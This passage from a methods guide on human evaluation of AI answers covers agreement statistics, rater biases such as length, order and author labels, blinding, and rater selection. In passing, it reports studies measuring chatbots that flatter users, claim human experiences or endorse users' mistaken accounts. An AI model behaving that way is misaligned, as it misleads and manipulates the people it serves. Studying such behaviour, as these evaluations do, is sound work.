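The raters' observed agreement was 0.90, just below the 0.905 expected by chance, so Cohen's kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Randolph's kappa is calculated as if guessing raters would reject half the answers, which puts chance agreement at 0.5 and kappa at (0.90 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.80.

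The gap arises because rejections are rare. When almost every answer passes, two raters who passed answers at random at the same high rate would agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters exceed that chance agreement, as a share of the small distance left to perfect agreement, so ten disagreements are enough to bring it close to zero. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this in 1990, and statisticians often call it the kappa paradox. In the next table, each rater still rejects five answers that the other passes, and only the number of answers both reject changes.

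| Both accept | Both reject | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Randolph's kappa | Agreement on rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 85 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 90 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0% |

The last column helps explain the values of Cohen's kappa. It divides twice the number of answers both raters rejected by the total number of rejections the two raters made. In the bottom row, the raters never rejected the same answer.

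Statistics for larger groups can have the same problem. Quarfoot and Levine examine it for measures including Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?* Both are also about −0.05 in the bottom row. Kilem Gwet's AC1 makes the opposite adjustment. For two options, it sets chance agreement at $2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, where $\bar{p}$ is the share of ratings that accept. This is small when one option dominates, so AC1 is 0.89 in the bottom row.

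Values from different statistics therefore cannot be compared. A study that reports Randolph's kappa of 0.80 may have had less consistent raters than one that reports Cohen's kappa of 0.50. Even two values of Cohen's kappa are hard to compare if answers in the two studies failed at very different rates.

Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose. Both raters put the system's pass rate at 95%, so their disagreement has little effect on that estimate. If the evaluation is meant to find dangerous answers, −0.05 is more useful, because the raters never rejected the same answer. The evaluator should publish the full table of verdicts so that readers can calculate any of these statistics. The evaluator should also add answers that are likely to fail, because 100 answers with no joint rejections give little evidence about whether the raters can recognise a bad one.

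### Where the usual thresholds come from

Researchers often describe a kappa value with a word. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) lists the usual scale: below 0 is poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and 0.81 to 1 almost perfect. Its two raters reached a kappa of 0.737, which the paper calls substantial and treats as evidence of a reliable ground truth.

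Richard Landis and Gary Koch published this scale in 1977, in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They wanted consistent labels for discussing an example about diagnosing multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions arbitrary and did not base them on how much harm a given level of disagreement causes.

Krippendorff set stricter thresholds. He advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.800. He also said that the standard should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do, but many people who use his thresholds leave this out. *Biases in the Blind Spot* gives 0.67 as the usual minimum for Cohen's kappa, which looks like Krippendorff's lower limit applied to a different statistic.

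A threshold can't mean the same thing for every statistic. Under Landis and Koch's labels, the agreement in the worked case would be poor by Cohen's kappa, substantial by Randolph's kappa and almost perfect by Gwet's AC1. An evaluator can set a better standard by asking how much harm the disagreements would do. An agreement of 0.5 may be good enough for comparing systems if two raters differ over small points of style, but 0.8 may be too low if they differ over which drug doses are dangerous.

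### Two recent evaluations

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for instance by flattering users or claiming to have human experiences. An automatic grader scored the replies, and the researchers checked it against people. Six raters worked in three pairs, and each pair judged 30 replies, answering yes or no to whether each reply broke the rule assigned to it.

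The paired raters agreed on 88.9% of the 90 replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Randolph's kappa would be almost the same, at 0.78, because neither verdict was rare. The kappas for the three pairs ranged from 0.63 to 0.93. With only 90 replies, these estimates are very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.90 for the overall kappa, which ranges from "substantial" to "almost perfect" agreement.

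A second study used 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules. Overall agreement was similar, at 86.7% and a kappa of 0.73, but it varied widely between rules:

| Rule the reply might break | Agreement between people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Uses "we" as if it were human | 95% | 0.90 |
| Adds unasked engagement hooks | 95% | 0.90 |
| Flatters the user | 90% | 0.76 |
| Expresses emotions of its own | 85% | 0.68 |
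| Offers itself in place of human relationships | 85% | 0.63 |
| Defers to the user's mistaken claims | 80% | 0.57 |
| Imitates human speech on purpose | 75% | 0.47 |

The low agreement on imitating human speech makes sense, since a rater has to decide whether casual wording helps communication or only makes the chatbot seem human. But the figure comes from 20 replies, so the true rate could plausibly be between 53% and 89%. The raters also belonged to the researchers' group, so people who had never discussed the rules might agree less.

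Clinicians agreed less often in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, October 2026). Fifteen doctors and pharmacists judged 250 items, including answers to health questions from Reddit, medical images and videos, answers to pharmacists' training questions, and letters between doctors. Fifty of the Reddit answers came from people the forum had tagged as physicians, and AI systems produced all the other items.

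Three or four clinicians rated each item on ten criteria, such as accuracy, safety and empathy, without being told which AI model had produced it. For each criterion, they said how far they agreed that the item met it, on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or marked the criterion as not applicable. The scale had no neutral point, so a clinician who thought a criterion applied had to either agree or disagree.

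Two clinicians chose exactly the same option between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time, depending on the type of task. When the researchers merged the four points into "agree" and "disagree", the range rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%, so much of the disagreement was about how good or bad an item was. The remaining fifth to two fifths of paired ratings differed on whether the item met the criterion or whether the criterion applied at all. Disputes over whether it applied may account for a good part of these. For the letters between doctors, clinicians marked the references criterion as not applicable more than half the time.

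Gwet's AC2, a weighted version of AC1, ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. Cornelisse and colleagues chose it because rare categories affect it less than other measures, so these values aren't comparable with EUDAIMONIA's 0.76. The tasks also differed, because Huang and colleagues' raters checked one stated rule per reply, while each clinician had to imagine an expert's answer and compare the item with it. Only three of the 15 clinicians were "very confident" they could do this, and eight were "somewhat confident". Clinicians who imagined different answers would have judged the same item by different standards.

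### What low agreement can mean

Low agreement may come from a poor guideline, careless raters, an item that has more than one reasonable verdict, or all three. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) asked 24 linguistics students to sort sentences from TED talks by the kind of opinion they express. Agreement was low. The categories overlap, none of the students was a native English speaker, and pairs of raters had no time in class to discuss their differences. An agreement score cannot separate these causes, so the evaluator has to collect more than single verdicts.

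#### Repeated ratings

Evaluators can have raters judge some items again after a delay, without showing them their first verdicts. Intra-rater agreement is how often a rater gives the same verdict both times.

Suppose raters split evenly on whether the rice answer is correct. In one group, half the raters always say Yes and half always say No. In another, everyone chooses as if by tossing a coin. In both groups, two raters picked at random agree about half the time. But in the first group everyone repeats their own verdict, while in the second only half do. If a rater says Yes with probability p, she repeats her verdict with probability

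$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 1 when she is certain and 0.5 when p is 0.5.

High intra-rater agreement with low agreement between raters suggests stable differences between the raters, such as British and American ideas of how long rice keeps. If both are low, the raters are either careless or undecided. Items with obvious verdicts help tell these apart, because careless raters will get some of those wrong too. Response sets, which let raters tick more than one option, also help, because an undecided rater can tick both options each time.

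Memory can inflate intra-rater agreement if the second rating comes too soon. Few evaluations of model answers measure this agreement. CQA-Eval did, but on only six question-answer pairs.

#### Written reasons

Raters' reasons for their ratings can show whether they disagree about the facts, the guideline or the question. If two raters cite different countries' limits for the rice answer, the question needs to specify a country. If both cite the same country but one writes "doesn't mention cooling", the guideline needs a rule on omissions. If a rater describes something that isn't in the answer, they probably misread it.

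Cornelisse and colleagues collected 4,010 written comments with their 9,600 ratings. On the pharmacists' training questions, the most common complaint, made in 73 comments, was that an answer left out components the clinician expected. Listing the critical points in advance should help here too. The researchers didn't ask clinicians to rate any item twice, so we can't tell from their data how much of the disagreement a second reading would have removed.

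Raters can record a reason with less effort by choosing a label than by writing a sentence. Imamovic and colleagues gave their students an "Ambiguous" label for sentences that fitted several categories and a separate "Uncertain" label. Such labels make doubt easier to count, but not to trace to its cause.

#### Separate analysis by criterion and item

If the same raters agree well on most criteria but poorly on one, carelessness is unlikely to be the cause of the disagreement, and the evaluator should examine the wording of that criterion. EUDAIMONIA's results fit this pattern, which an average over all nine rules would have hidden.

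An average over items can hide just as much. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* reports an alpha of 0.57 for ratings of how well commit messages (programmers' notes on code changes) describe what changed. For the 45% of messages on which the six raters disagreed most, alpha was 0.24. Part of this drop is automatic, because the researchers selected those messages for their high disagreement. Reading them can still show where the guideline fails, but the lower alpha is not independent proof that they are harder to judge.

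The different checks point to different repairs:

| What the evaluator finds | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raters change their verdicts, even on obvious items | Carelessness or poor training | Retrain or replace the raters |
| Raters repeat their verdicts but apply a criterion differently | Vague guideline | Define the criterion and add examples |
| Raters repeat their verdicts but read the question differently | Ambiguous item | Add the missing fact or record both verdicts |
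| Raters understand the rules and still accept several verdicts | Open item | Report the disagreement as a result |

### Is human agreement a ceiling for automatic graders?

An automatic grader can sometimes exceed the level of agreement between people, although developers often treat that level as the upper limit. Their assumption seems reasonable because a grader can hardly match two people who contradict each other.

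Suppose every answer has one right verdict and each rater finds it 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. A grader that is always right agrees with each rater 80% of the time. In this example, any grader more accurate than a single rater will agree with raters more often than the supposed ceiling of 68%.

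Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) confirmed this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two artificial raters labelled items with some randomness, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The model did better because it always chose the likelier label, while the raters sometimes chose the other one. Its agreement stayed higher than theirs under many conditions, including some where one rater was stricter than the other, but was lower when the raters' verdicts depended heavily on information the model lacked. The paper also cites 20 real systems that exceeded human agreement.

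#### Unfair comparisons

A grader can score above human agreement without being better than a person, because developers often compare the grader with a majority verdict or an average but compare people only with one another. In the example above, the majority of three raters is right 89.6% of the time. A grader that is right 80% of the time, the same as each rater, agrees with that majority in about 74% of cases, while two raters agree with each other in 68%.

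The same effect appears in real data. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with people who rated answers in eight Indian languages. On task quality, a criterion with requirements that raters could verify, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.418 with those of a single rater, lower than the 0.474 between pairs of raters. The models' correlation rose to 0.519 against the average of three raters, but that figure isn't comparable with 0.474, which measures agreement between individuals. On two criteria that were more subjective, the models reached 58% and 66% of the human level.

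*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* compares models with human raters fairly by holding out one rater at a time and measuring that person's agreement with the median of the others. On commit messages where raters disagreed most about how well the message conveyed the reason for a change, GPT-4 reached an alpha of 0.63 against the raters' median, compared with 0.40 among the raters. A held-out rater reached 0.57, which was not significantly different from GPT-4's score. Over all items, the graders from the original studies scored below the held-out rater in all nine comparisons, though two of the gaps were too small or uncertain to matter much. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not score consistently better.

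Looking only at disputed items also distorts the results. Raters agree poorly on these items by definition, so almost any outsider seems to do better. The researchers tested this by putting a person in the grader's place on disputed summaries of computer code. The person appeared to beat the other raters by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo under the same conditions.

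In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having five radiologists supply the reference verdicts on chest X-rays and testing three different radiologists against them. The three matched the majority verdict about 95% of the time when the five were nearly unanimous, but only 63% of the time when the five split three to two, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A poor grader can look as good as an expert on such split cases, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

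#### Agreement with whom, and about what

Human agreement is still a useful reference point if the comparison is fair. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses it to set a target range. People in that study agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.801, and a grader counts as human-like if its own average is within one standard deviation of that figure. A grader can fall outside the range by agreeing too much or too little.

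How an automatic grader compares with human raters can also depend on the criterion. In EUDAIMONIA's second study, the grader agreed with individual people better than they agreed with each other on three of the nine rules. On imitation of human speech, the grader's kappa with people was 0.65, compared with 0.47 between people. On flattery, it was 0.44, compared with 0.76 between people. The grader was compared with single raters, so averaging across raters did not raise its kappa, but the human figures again come from 20 replies per rule.

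A grader can agree with human raters more closely than they agree with each other and still be wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes a model's agreement with human labels from its accuracy against the true answer, which nobody can observe directly. A grader that shares its raters' mistakes will score well on agreement despite being inaccurate.

The choice of raters can matter more than any of these corrections. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one automatic grader with two groups of people who had scored the same 1,600 summaries. The grader's correlation with three experts was between 0.43 and 0.61, but its correlation with five crowd workers was only 0.03 to 0.07. The crowd workers' combined scores were reliable, so they were not answering at random. The experts' scores predicted the crowd workers' scores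 no better than the grader's did. A developer who had hired only the crowd workers would have rejected a grader that the experts' ratings supported.

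## How source labels, order and style sway raters, and how to prevent it

Raters can share a bias before they start, like the three British raters who failed the answer "a few days" for a user in Chicago. The rating screen can also create a shared bias. If two models give identical advice on storing rice and the screen names one as a famous company's newest model, every rater may prefer that model's answer.

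### Author labels

People often treat the author's identity as evidence of quality, especially when a text is hard to judge on its own. Haverals and Martin (2026) tested this on literary style in *The Human-Authorship Halo*. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial bus journey in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. 556 people each compared five pairs, choosing the passage that better matched a given style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. The left-right order was random, and each person saw only one kind of labelling.

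| Labels on the two passages | Share of choices that went to GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped, so that GPT-4's text appeared to be Queneau's | 61.5% |

Changing the labels moved the result by 13.7 percentage points. This is conventionally a small effect (Cohen's h of 0.28), but it was enough to erase the slight preference for GPT-4 that people showed when they saw no labels. Many comparisons between leading models have margins smaller than 13.7 points.

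One label named Queneau and his translator, while the other read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so some of the effect may come from Queneau's fame. Haverals and Martin found the same pattern with neutral labels, but they tested those only on language models. The effect may be weaker for factual answers, because a rater who can look up the official limit for rice has less need to rely on the author's name.

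### Expectations about the system

A description of the system can sway raters too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 162 people each used one of six GPT and Claude models to create an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. Before starting, a third of them read an accurate page about their model, a third read a page describing a stronger model, and a third read a page describing a weaker one.

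People who had read about a stronger model rated the intelligence of the model they were about to use at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who had read about a weaker one, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations. On a scale for usefulness and ease of use, the gap was 0.43 standard deviations. Both gaps narrowed after the three tasks but did not disappear. GPT-5's scores for the quality of the finished work depended on the model people actually used, but not significantly on the description they had read.

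The remaining gap may understate the effect because the people with inflated expectations had weaker models on average, since nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst.

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. Changes in users' ratings correlated with whether they felt the model had met their expectations, but not with the quality of their work. That feeling is itself an opinion of the model, so it would tend to rise and fall with the ratings anyway. The users were also giving a general impression of a whole session. Expectations probably matter less when a rater judges one answer using a detailed guideline.

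The paper recommends either hiding the model's identity from raters or asking them beforehand how good they expect the system to be and including their answers in the statistical analysis. Hiding the identity is simpler where possible, because the statistical adjustment depends on how well the question measures raters' expectations.

### Blinding, and how it leaked in GDPval

Blinding means hiding from raters which system or person produced an answer. The evaluator removes source names from the screen, file names and document properties, and checks the answer's text for mentions of its source. Fixed labels such as "System B" can also sway raters, who may form an opinion of System B after a few items. Using new random labels for each item avoids this.

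OpenAI's GDPval shows how hard it is to blind raters fully. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names, but acknowledge that experts may still have recognised which model produced some of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The researchers left these clues in because they did not want to alter the work's style or content.

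Replacing "Grok" with "the assistant" would have taken almost no effort and removed the most obvious clue to which model wrote the answer. Rewriting first-person sentences or changing the punctuation is harder to justify, because the experts would then be grading the editor's work as well as the model's.

Evaluators can test their blinding by asking raters to guess the source after each verdict. If raters compare a human's work with a model's and make 200 guesses, about 100 should be right by luck. If 130 are right, that would mean raters can often tell which is which. Raters should also explain their guesses, because a correct guess doesn't always mean the answer revealed its source. A rater who writes "It called itself Grok" has seen a leak, but one who writes "the totals were wrong, so I assumed it was the model" is guessing from the answer's quality.

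Raters can also learn to recognise models over time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a public ranking in which users of a chat service compare two replies. The service reveals the models' names only after the user votes. About 60% of participants made three or fewer comparisons, so most had little chance to learn each model's habits. Paid raters who judge hundreds of answers would have far more opportunity, so evaluators should not reveal names to them until the whole project is over.

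One of the two replies in Showdown also comes from the model the user was already talking to, so the user may recognise its style. Scale AI's analysis includes a term for this.

### Which answer comes first

The order in which raters read two answers can favor either one. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, warn of anchoring, in which the first thing raters read too strongly influences how they judge what follows. The second answer also has an advantage, because it is fresher in the rater's memory.

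The evidence on whether answer order sways human raters is mixed, and the effects look small. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that raters choosing between two model answers favoured the second by 5.1 percentage points. It suggests a recency effect, but notes that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the order was random, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. Some raters could still lean towards the first answer and others towards the second, with the two groups cancelling out.

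Having the software randomly choose which system appears first in each comparison costs almost nothing. Balancing the order is slightly better, because each system then appears first in exactly half the comparisons. With only 20 comparisons, random choice would put either system first 14 or more times in about 12% of evaluations.

Suppose system A wins 60% of its comparisons when it appears first and 48% when it appears second. With $w_1$ and $w_2$ for these two rates, the balanced win rate and the advantage of going first are

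$$\frac{w_1 + w_2}{2} = 54\%, \qquad \frac{w_1 - w_2}{2} = 6 \text{ points}$$

An evaluator who always showed A first would have reported a rate of 60%. But with only 100 comparisons in each order, the 12-point gap between the two rates could easily be due to chance. Measuring an order effect requires a large evaluation, but even a small evaluation can show each answer first equally often.

Balancing prevents order from favouring either system, but it does not recover the verdicts that order decided. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) makes this point about language models that choose between texts, and the arithmetic is the same for people. Suppose raters prefer A 80% of the time when they judge the content, but in a fifth of comparisons they simply pick by position. A's balanced win rate is then

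$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 74\%$$

A still wins, but by less than it should.

#### Testing for order bias by swapping the answers

To see how often order decides the verdict, an evaluator can show the same pairs in both orders. Suppose raters judge 100 pairs twice, with these results:

| Outcome across the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same answer wins both times | 70 |
| The same position wins both times | 12 |
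| One verdict is a tie and the other is not | 10 |
| Both verdicts are ties | 8 |

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) uses these four categories for automatic graders. The verdict stayed the same after the swap in 78% of pairs, including stable ties, and reversed completely in 12%.

With human raters, some reversals come from ordinary inconsistency. A rater who finds two answers equally good and guesses each time will pick the same position twice in half of her pairs, but these guesses should favour the first position about as often as the second. If the first position won both times in 10 of the 12 reversed pairs and the second in only 2, order is the more likely cause, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

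The same rater can judge both orders if enough time passes for her to forget her first verdict. If different raters judge them, their disagreements will cause more reversals, but comparing the first and second positions still works.

Evaluators who have already collected ratings in varied order can estimate the effect from them. *DIAL* (2026) describes an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies Elo ratings, that dates from 1977. In its simplest form, it is

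$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \delta x), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two systems, and x is 1 if A appears first and −1 if it appears second. The fitted value of δ measures the advantage of appearing first, so the estimated strengths no longer include it. This works only if the order varied, because if A always came first, the data could not separate its strength from its position.

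### Which features of an answer predict preference

Hiding source labels and randomizing the order of answers do not change their style. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) examined which features of long answers correlate with human preference. They assembled 1.3 million preferences between pairs of answers and sampled 5,074 of them. They used software to score each answer on nine features, then used a regression to predict the preferred answer from the differences in scores.

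| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

If two answers are otherwise equal, the one that scores a point higher on a feature with weight w has a σ(w) chance of being preferred. That chance is 64% for coherence but only 51% for factuality.

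These weights are weak evidence that readers ignore the truth. The software may measure factuality poorly, and many pairs may contain two accurate answers. The negative weight for relevance is another reason for caution, since readers are unlikely to want irrelevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers scored well on relevance and then lost, but overlapping features could also have distorted one another's weights. About 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where votes on comments stood in for preferences, so trained raters may behave differently. The regression predicted the preferred answer 68% of the time.

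In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in model-written answers and had people compare the answers. Crowd workers gave similar scores to sets of answers with different degrees of factual error, which suggests that they did not check facts consistently. Experts did check facts, though imperfectly, and favoured longer answers less than the other judges did.

### Length

People choose longer answers more often than shorter ones. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), they chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons. In Scale AI's data, an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer and 20% of the time when 2,000 tokens shorter.

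Longer answers often contain more useful information, so neither figure shows that length itself sways raters. For example, a rice answer that mentions cooling is longer and better than one that doesn't. CQA-Eval's finding on length could have the same explanation.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated style from content by rewriting answers. For each of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), a language model produced 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. It rewrote both answers in each pair so that any traces of rewriting would appear in both. Three people then judged each pair.

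On average, the exaggerated features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12). That average covers all five features, so it is only indirect evidence about length, but it fits the idea that people reward added content more than padding. Most of these raters had to justify their choices in writing, so they may have read more carefully than visitors to a public website.

Length seems to matter more when raters can't judge the content. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people a model's answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each was to be right. Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the versions without an explanation had about nine.

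In one study, longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is guessing. Most participants were not experts, and those given trivia questions were told not to look up the answers. Raters who have reference material should be harder to mislead.

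### Confident and fluent wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* proposed in 2023 that raters are more likely to believe a statement when it sounds sure. Steyvers and colleagues tested this idea by having three models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of their answers. Each step up in stated certainty raised people's confidence in all three models' answers. The data were more than 100 times as likely if the wording mattered as if it didn't. Some of the unsure explanations also gave reasons for doubt, so the longer explanations varied in content as well as tone.

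Relying on tone is reasonable if a model sounds sure only when it is likely to be right. When Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a rater who is checking correctness should ignore tone. If one model says "reheating definitely destroys the toxin" and another says "I think some toxins survive reheating", she should mark the first wrong and the second right.

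Fluent writing can also sway raters. According to Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, people tend to judge information as true when it is easy to read, and their overall impression of a text affects how they rate its separate qualities (the halo effect). Asking raters to score an answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 makes these mistakes more likely. Of the 19 papers the researchers sampled from leading medical journals, nine used such impression-based scales to judge factual correctness and completeness.

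#### Rating correctness before style

Elangovan, Liu and colleagues recommend breaking a text into single facts and checking each one. An evaluator can also split the rating into two stages. Raters first see the answer as plain text and compare each claim with a reference. After submitting their verdicts, they see the original layout and rate the answer's clarity and presentation. They can't change the earlier verdicts, so a professional-looking layout can't raise the correctness score.

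The recommendation comes from a position paper that did not test it experimentally. CQA-Eval offers some support, because the longer answers no longer scored higher on correctness when physicians judged one sentence at a time. Like sentence rating, the method is better suited to judging correctness than relevance or coherence.

### Formatting, tone and waiting time

Many models write in Markdown, a simple code that chat programs turn into headings, bold text and lists. Readers like this formatting. In the preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. Lists also made answers more popular in the rewriting experiment, where most other features did not, so the layout itself probably causes some of the preference.

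The way an evaluator collects answers can also cause differences in formatting. Scale AI used models' raw output, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often answered without Markdown. After a statistical correction for formatting, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth. An evaluator who wants to compare models as users see them should collect answers from the finished product or ask every model for the same format.

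Cheerful answers also tend to win votes. Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, had a language model label the tone of each answer. According to Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. As with length, this may be because better models write more cheerful answers.

Scale AI found that users preferred replies that took longer to load. It suspects users took the wait as a sign of careful thought, though slower models may also write better answers.

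Displaying both answers in the same format removes several of these cues. The evaluator uses the same font and column width, renders Markdown for both or strips it from both, and reveals the answers together once both are complete, so raters can't tell which model was slower. The answers can still differ in length, tone and word choice, so evaluators who want to remove the influence of these differences need another method.

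### Correcting for length with statistics

One option is to let raters choose freely and adjust the results afterwards. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced this kind of style control to Arena's ranking in August 2024. They added style terms to the Bradley–Terry model. With length as the only term, the model is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z), \qquad z = \frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

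where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the two answers. (The published version also rescales z.) Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different.

Suppose two models, A and B, are equally strong and γ is 1. If A writes 300 tokens and B writes 100, z is 0.5 and A wins 62% of the time. The length term accounts for this lead, so the fitted strengths of A and B are equal.

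Li and colleagues controlled for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, and found that length mattered most. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. In Scale AI's ranking, correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

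These shifts show that the correction matters, but not that the corrected ranking is right. Li and colleagues warn that length may correlate with real quality. If a model's longer rice answers win because they include advice on cooling, the regression will attribute some of that success to length, so the correction can penalize completeness as well as padding. Evaluators should publish the ranking with and without the correction, and readers should be wary of any conclusion that holds in only one of the two.

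An evaluator can avoid the problem by giving every system the same word limit. Raters then compare answers of similar length, and nobody has to estimate γ. But the test now measures how well models write short answers, and they may answer ordinary users differently.

### When style is part of quality

Removing differences in style can also remove something the evaluation should measure. In GDPval, the experts judged finished work such as slides and reports, where structure and appearance were part of the job. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. If Patwardhan and colleagues had converted everything to plain text, they would have improved the blinding but hidden one of Claude's main strengths.

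They would also have hidden real faults. Black squares appeared in more than half of the PDF files GPT-5 made, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. When the researchers told the model to check its layouts and avoid unnecessary length, among other things, the squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate against human professionals rose by five percentage points. A client would notice these faults, so graders should see them too.

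How much style to remove therefore depends on the criterion. Raters can judge the correctness of the rice answer from plain text. If the criterion is whether a worried user can find the storage time quickly, a short list may be better than a paragraph, and raters should see the answer as the user would. An evaluation that needs both criteria can score them separately, so that an attractive layout cannot make up for a false claim about toxins.

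## Choosing, training and checking raters

An evaluation that scores correctness and clarity separately may need different people for each. A food safety adviser can tell whether the rice answer is correct, but ordinary cooks know better whether they could follow it. Evaluators mostly recruit from four groups:

| Raters | Criteria they suit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers from an online platform | Anything visible in the answer, such as whether it mentions cooling | Little specialist knowledge, and nobody can watch them work |
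| Trained contractors | Criteria that a guideline can define fully | They may learn the guideline's mistakes too |
| Domain experts | Correctness and dangerous omissions | Scarce, and may misjudge what lay readers understand |
| Intended users | Clarity, tone and helpfulness | May like an answer that is wrong |

Kraus and Kroll sort tasks by how much they depend on the rater's background. Counting the words in a document doesn't depend on it, so if raters disagree, at least one has made a mistake. Raters can reasonably disagree about what a blurry image shows, even with a clear guideline. Deciding whether a comment is sexist depends on the rater's experience and beliefs, so the evaluator needs raters who represent the people who will read the comments, rather than a panel of linguists.

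### Experts and lay raters on the same answers

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had experts and lay people judge the same emotional-support replies. GPT-5.6 wrote the replies to Reddit posts, acting as a friend, as a therapist or with no assigned role. Raters recorded whether each reply soothed the user, offered another way to see the situation (reframing), or endorsed the user's account of what happened and who was to blame. Two raters with clinical training judged 60 replies. Ninety-four American adults recruited through Prolific judged the same 60 and 30 more, with about three ratings per reply.

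| Behaviour | Agreement between the two experts | Agreement between lay raters | Lay average against expert average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The middle column is an intraclass correlation, and the other two are weighted kappas. Averaging several lay raters helped, but by majority vote they still caught only 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both experts had marked. Those 30 were probably among the clearer cases, since both experts noticed them, so lay raters may miss a larger share of the subtle ones.

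Lay raters also gave almost the same helpfulness score to replies written as a friend (2.87 out of 4) and replies written as a therapist (2.78), although the friend replies endorsed the user's account more often. An evaluator who asked only about helpfulness would have missed this difference. But clinical training did not make endorsement easy to judge, since the experts' own agreement on it was just 0.40.

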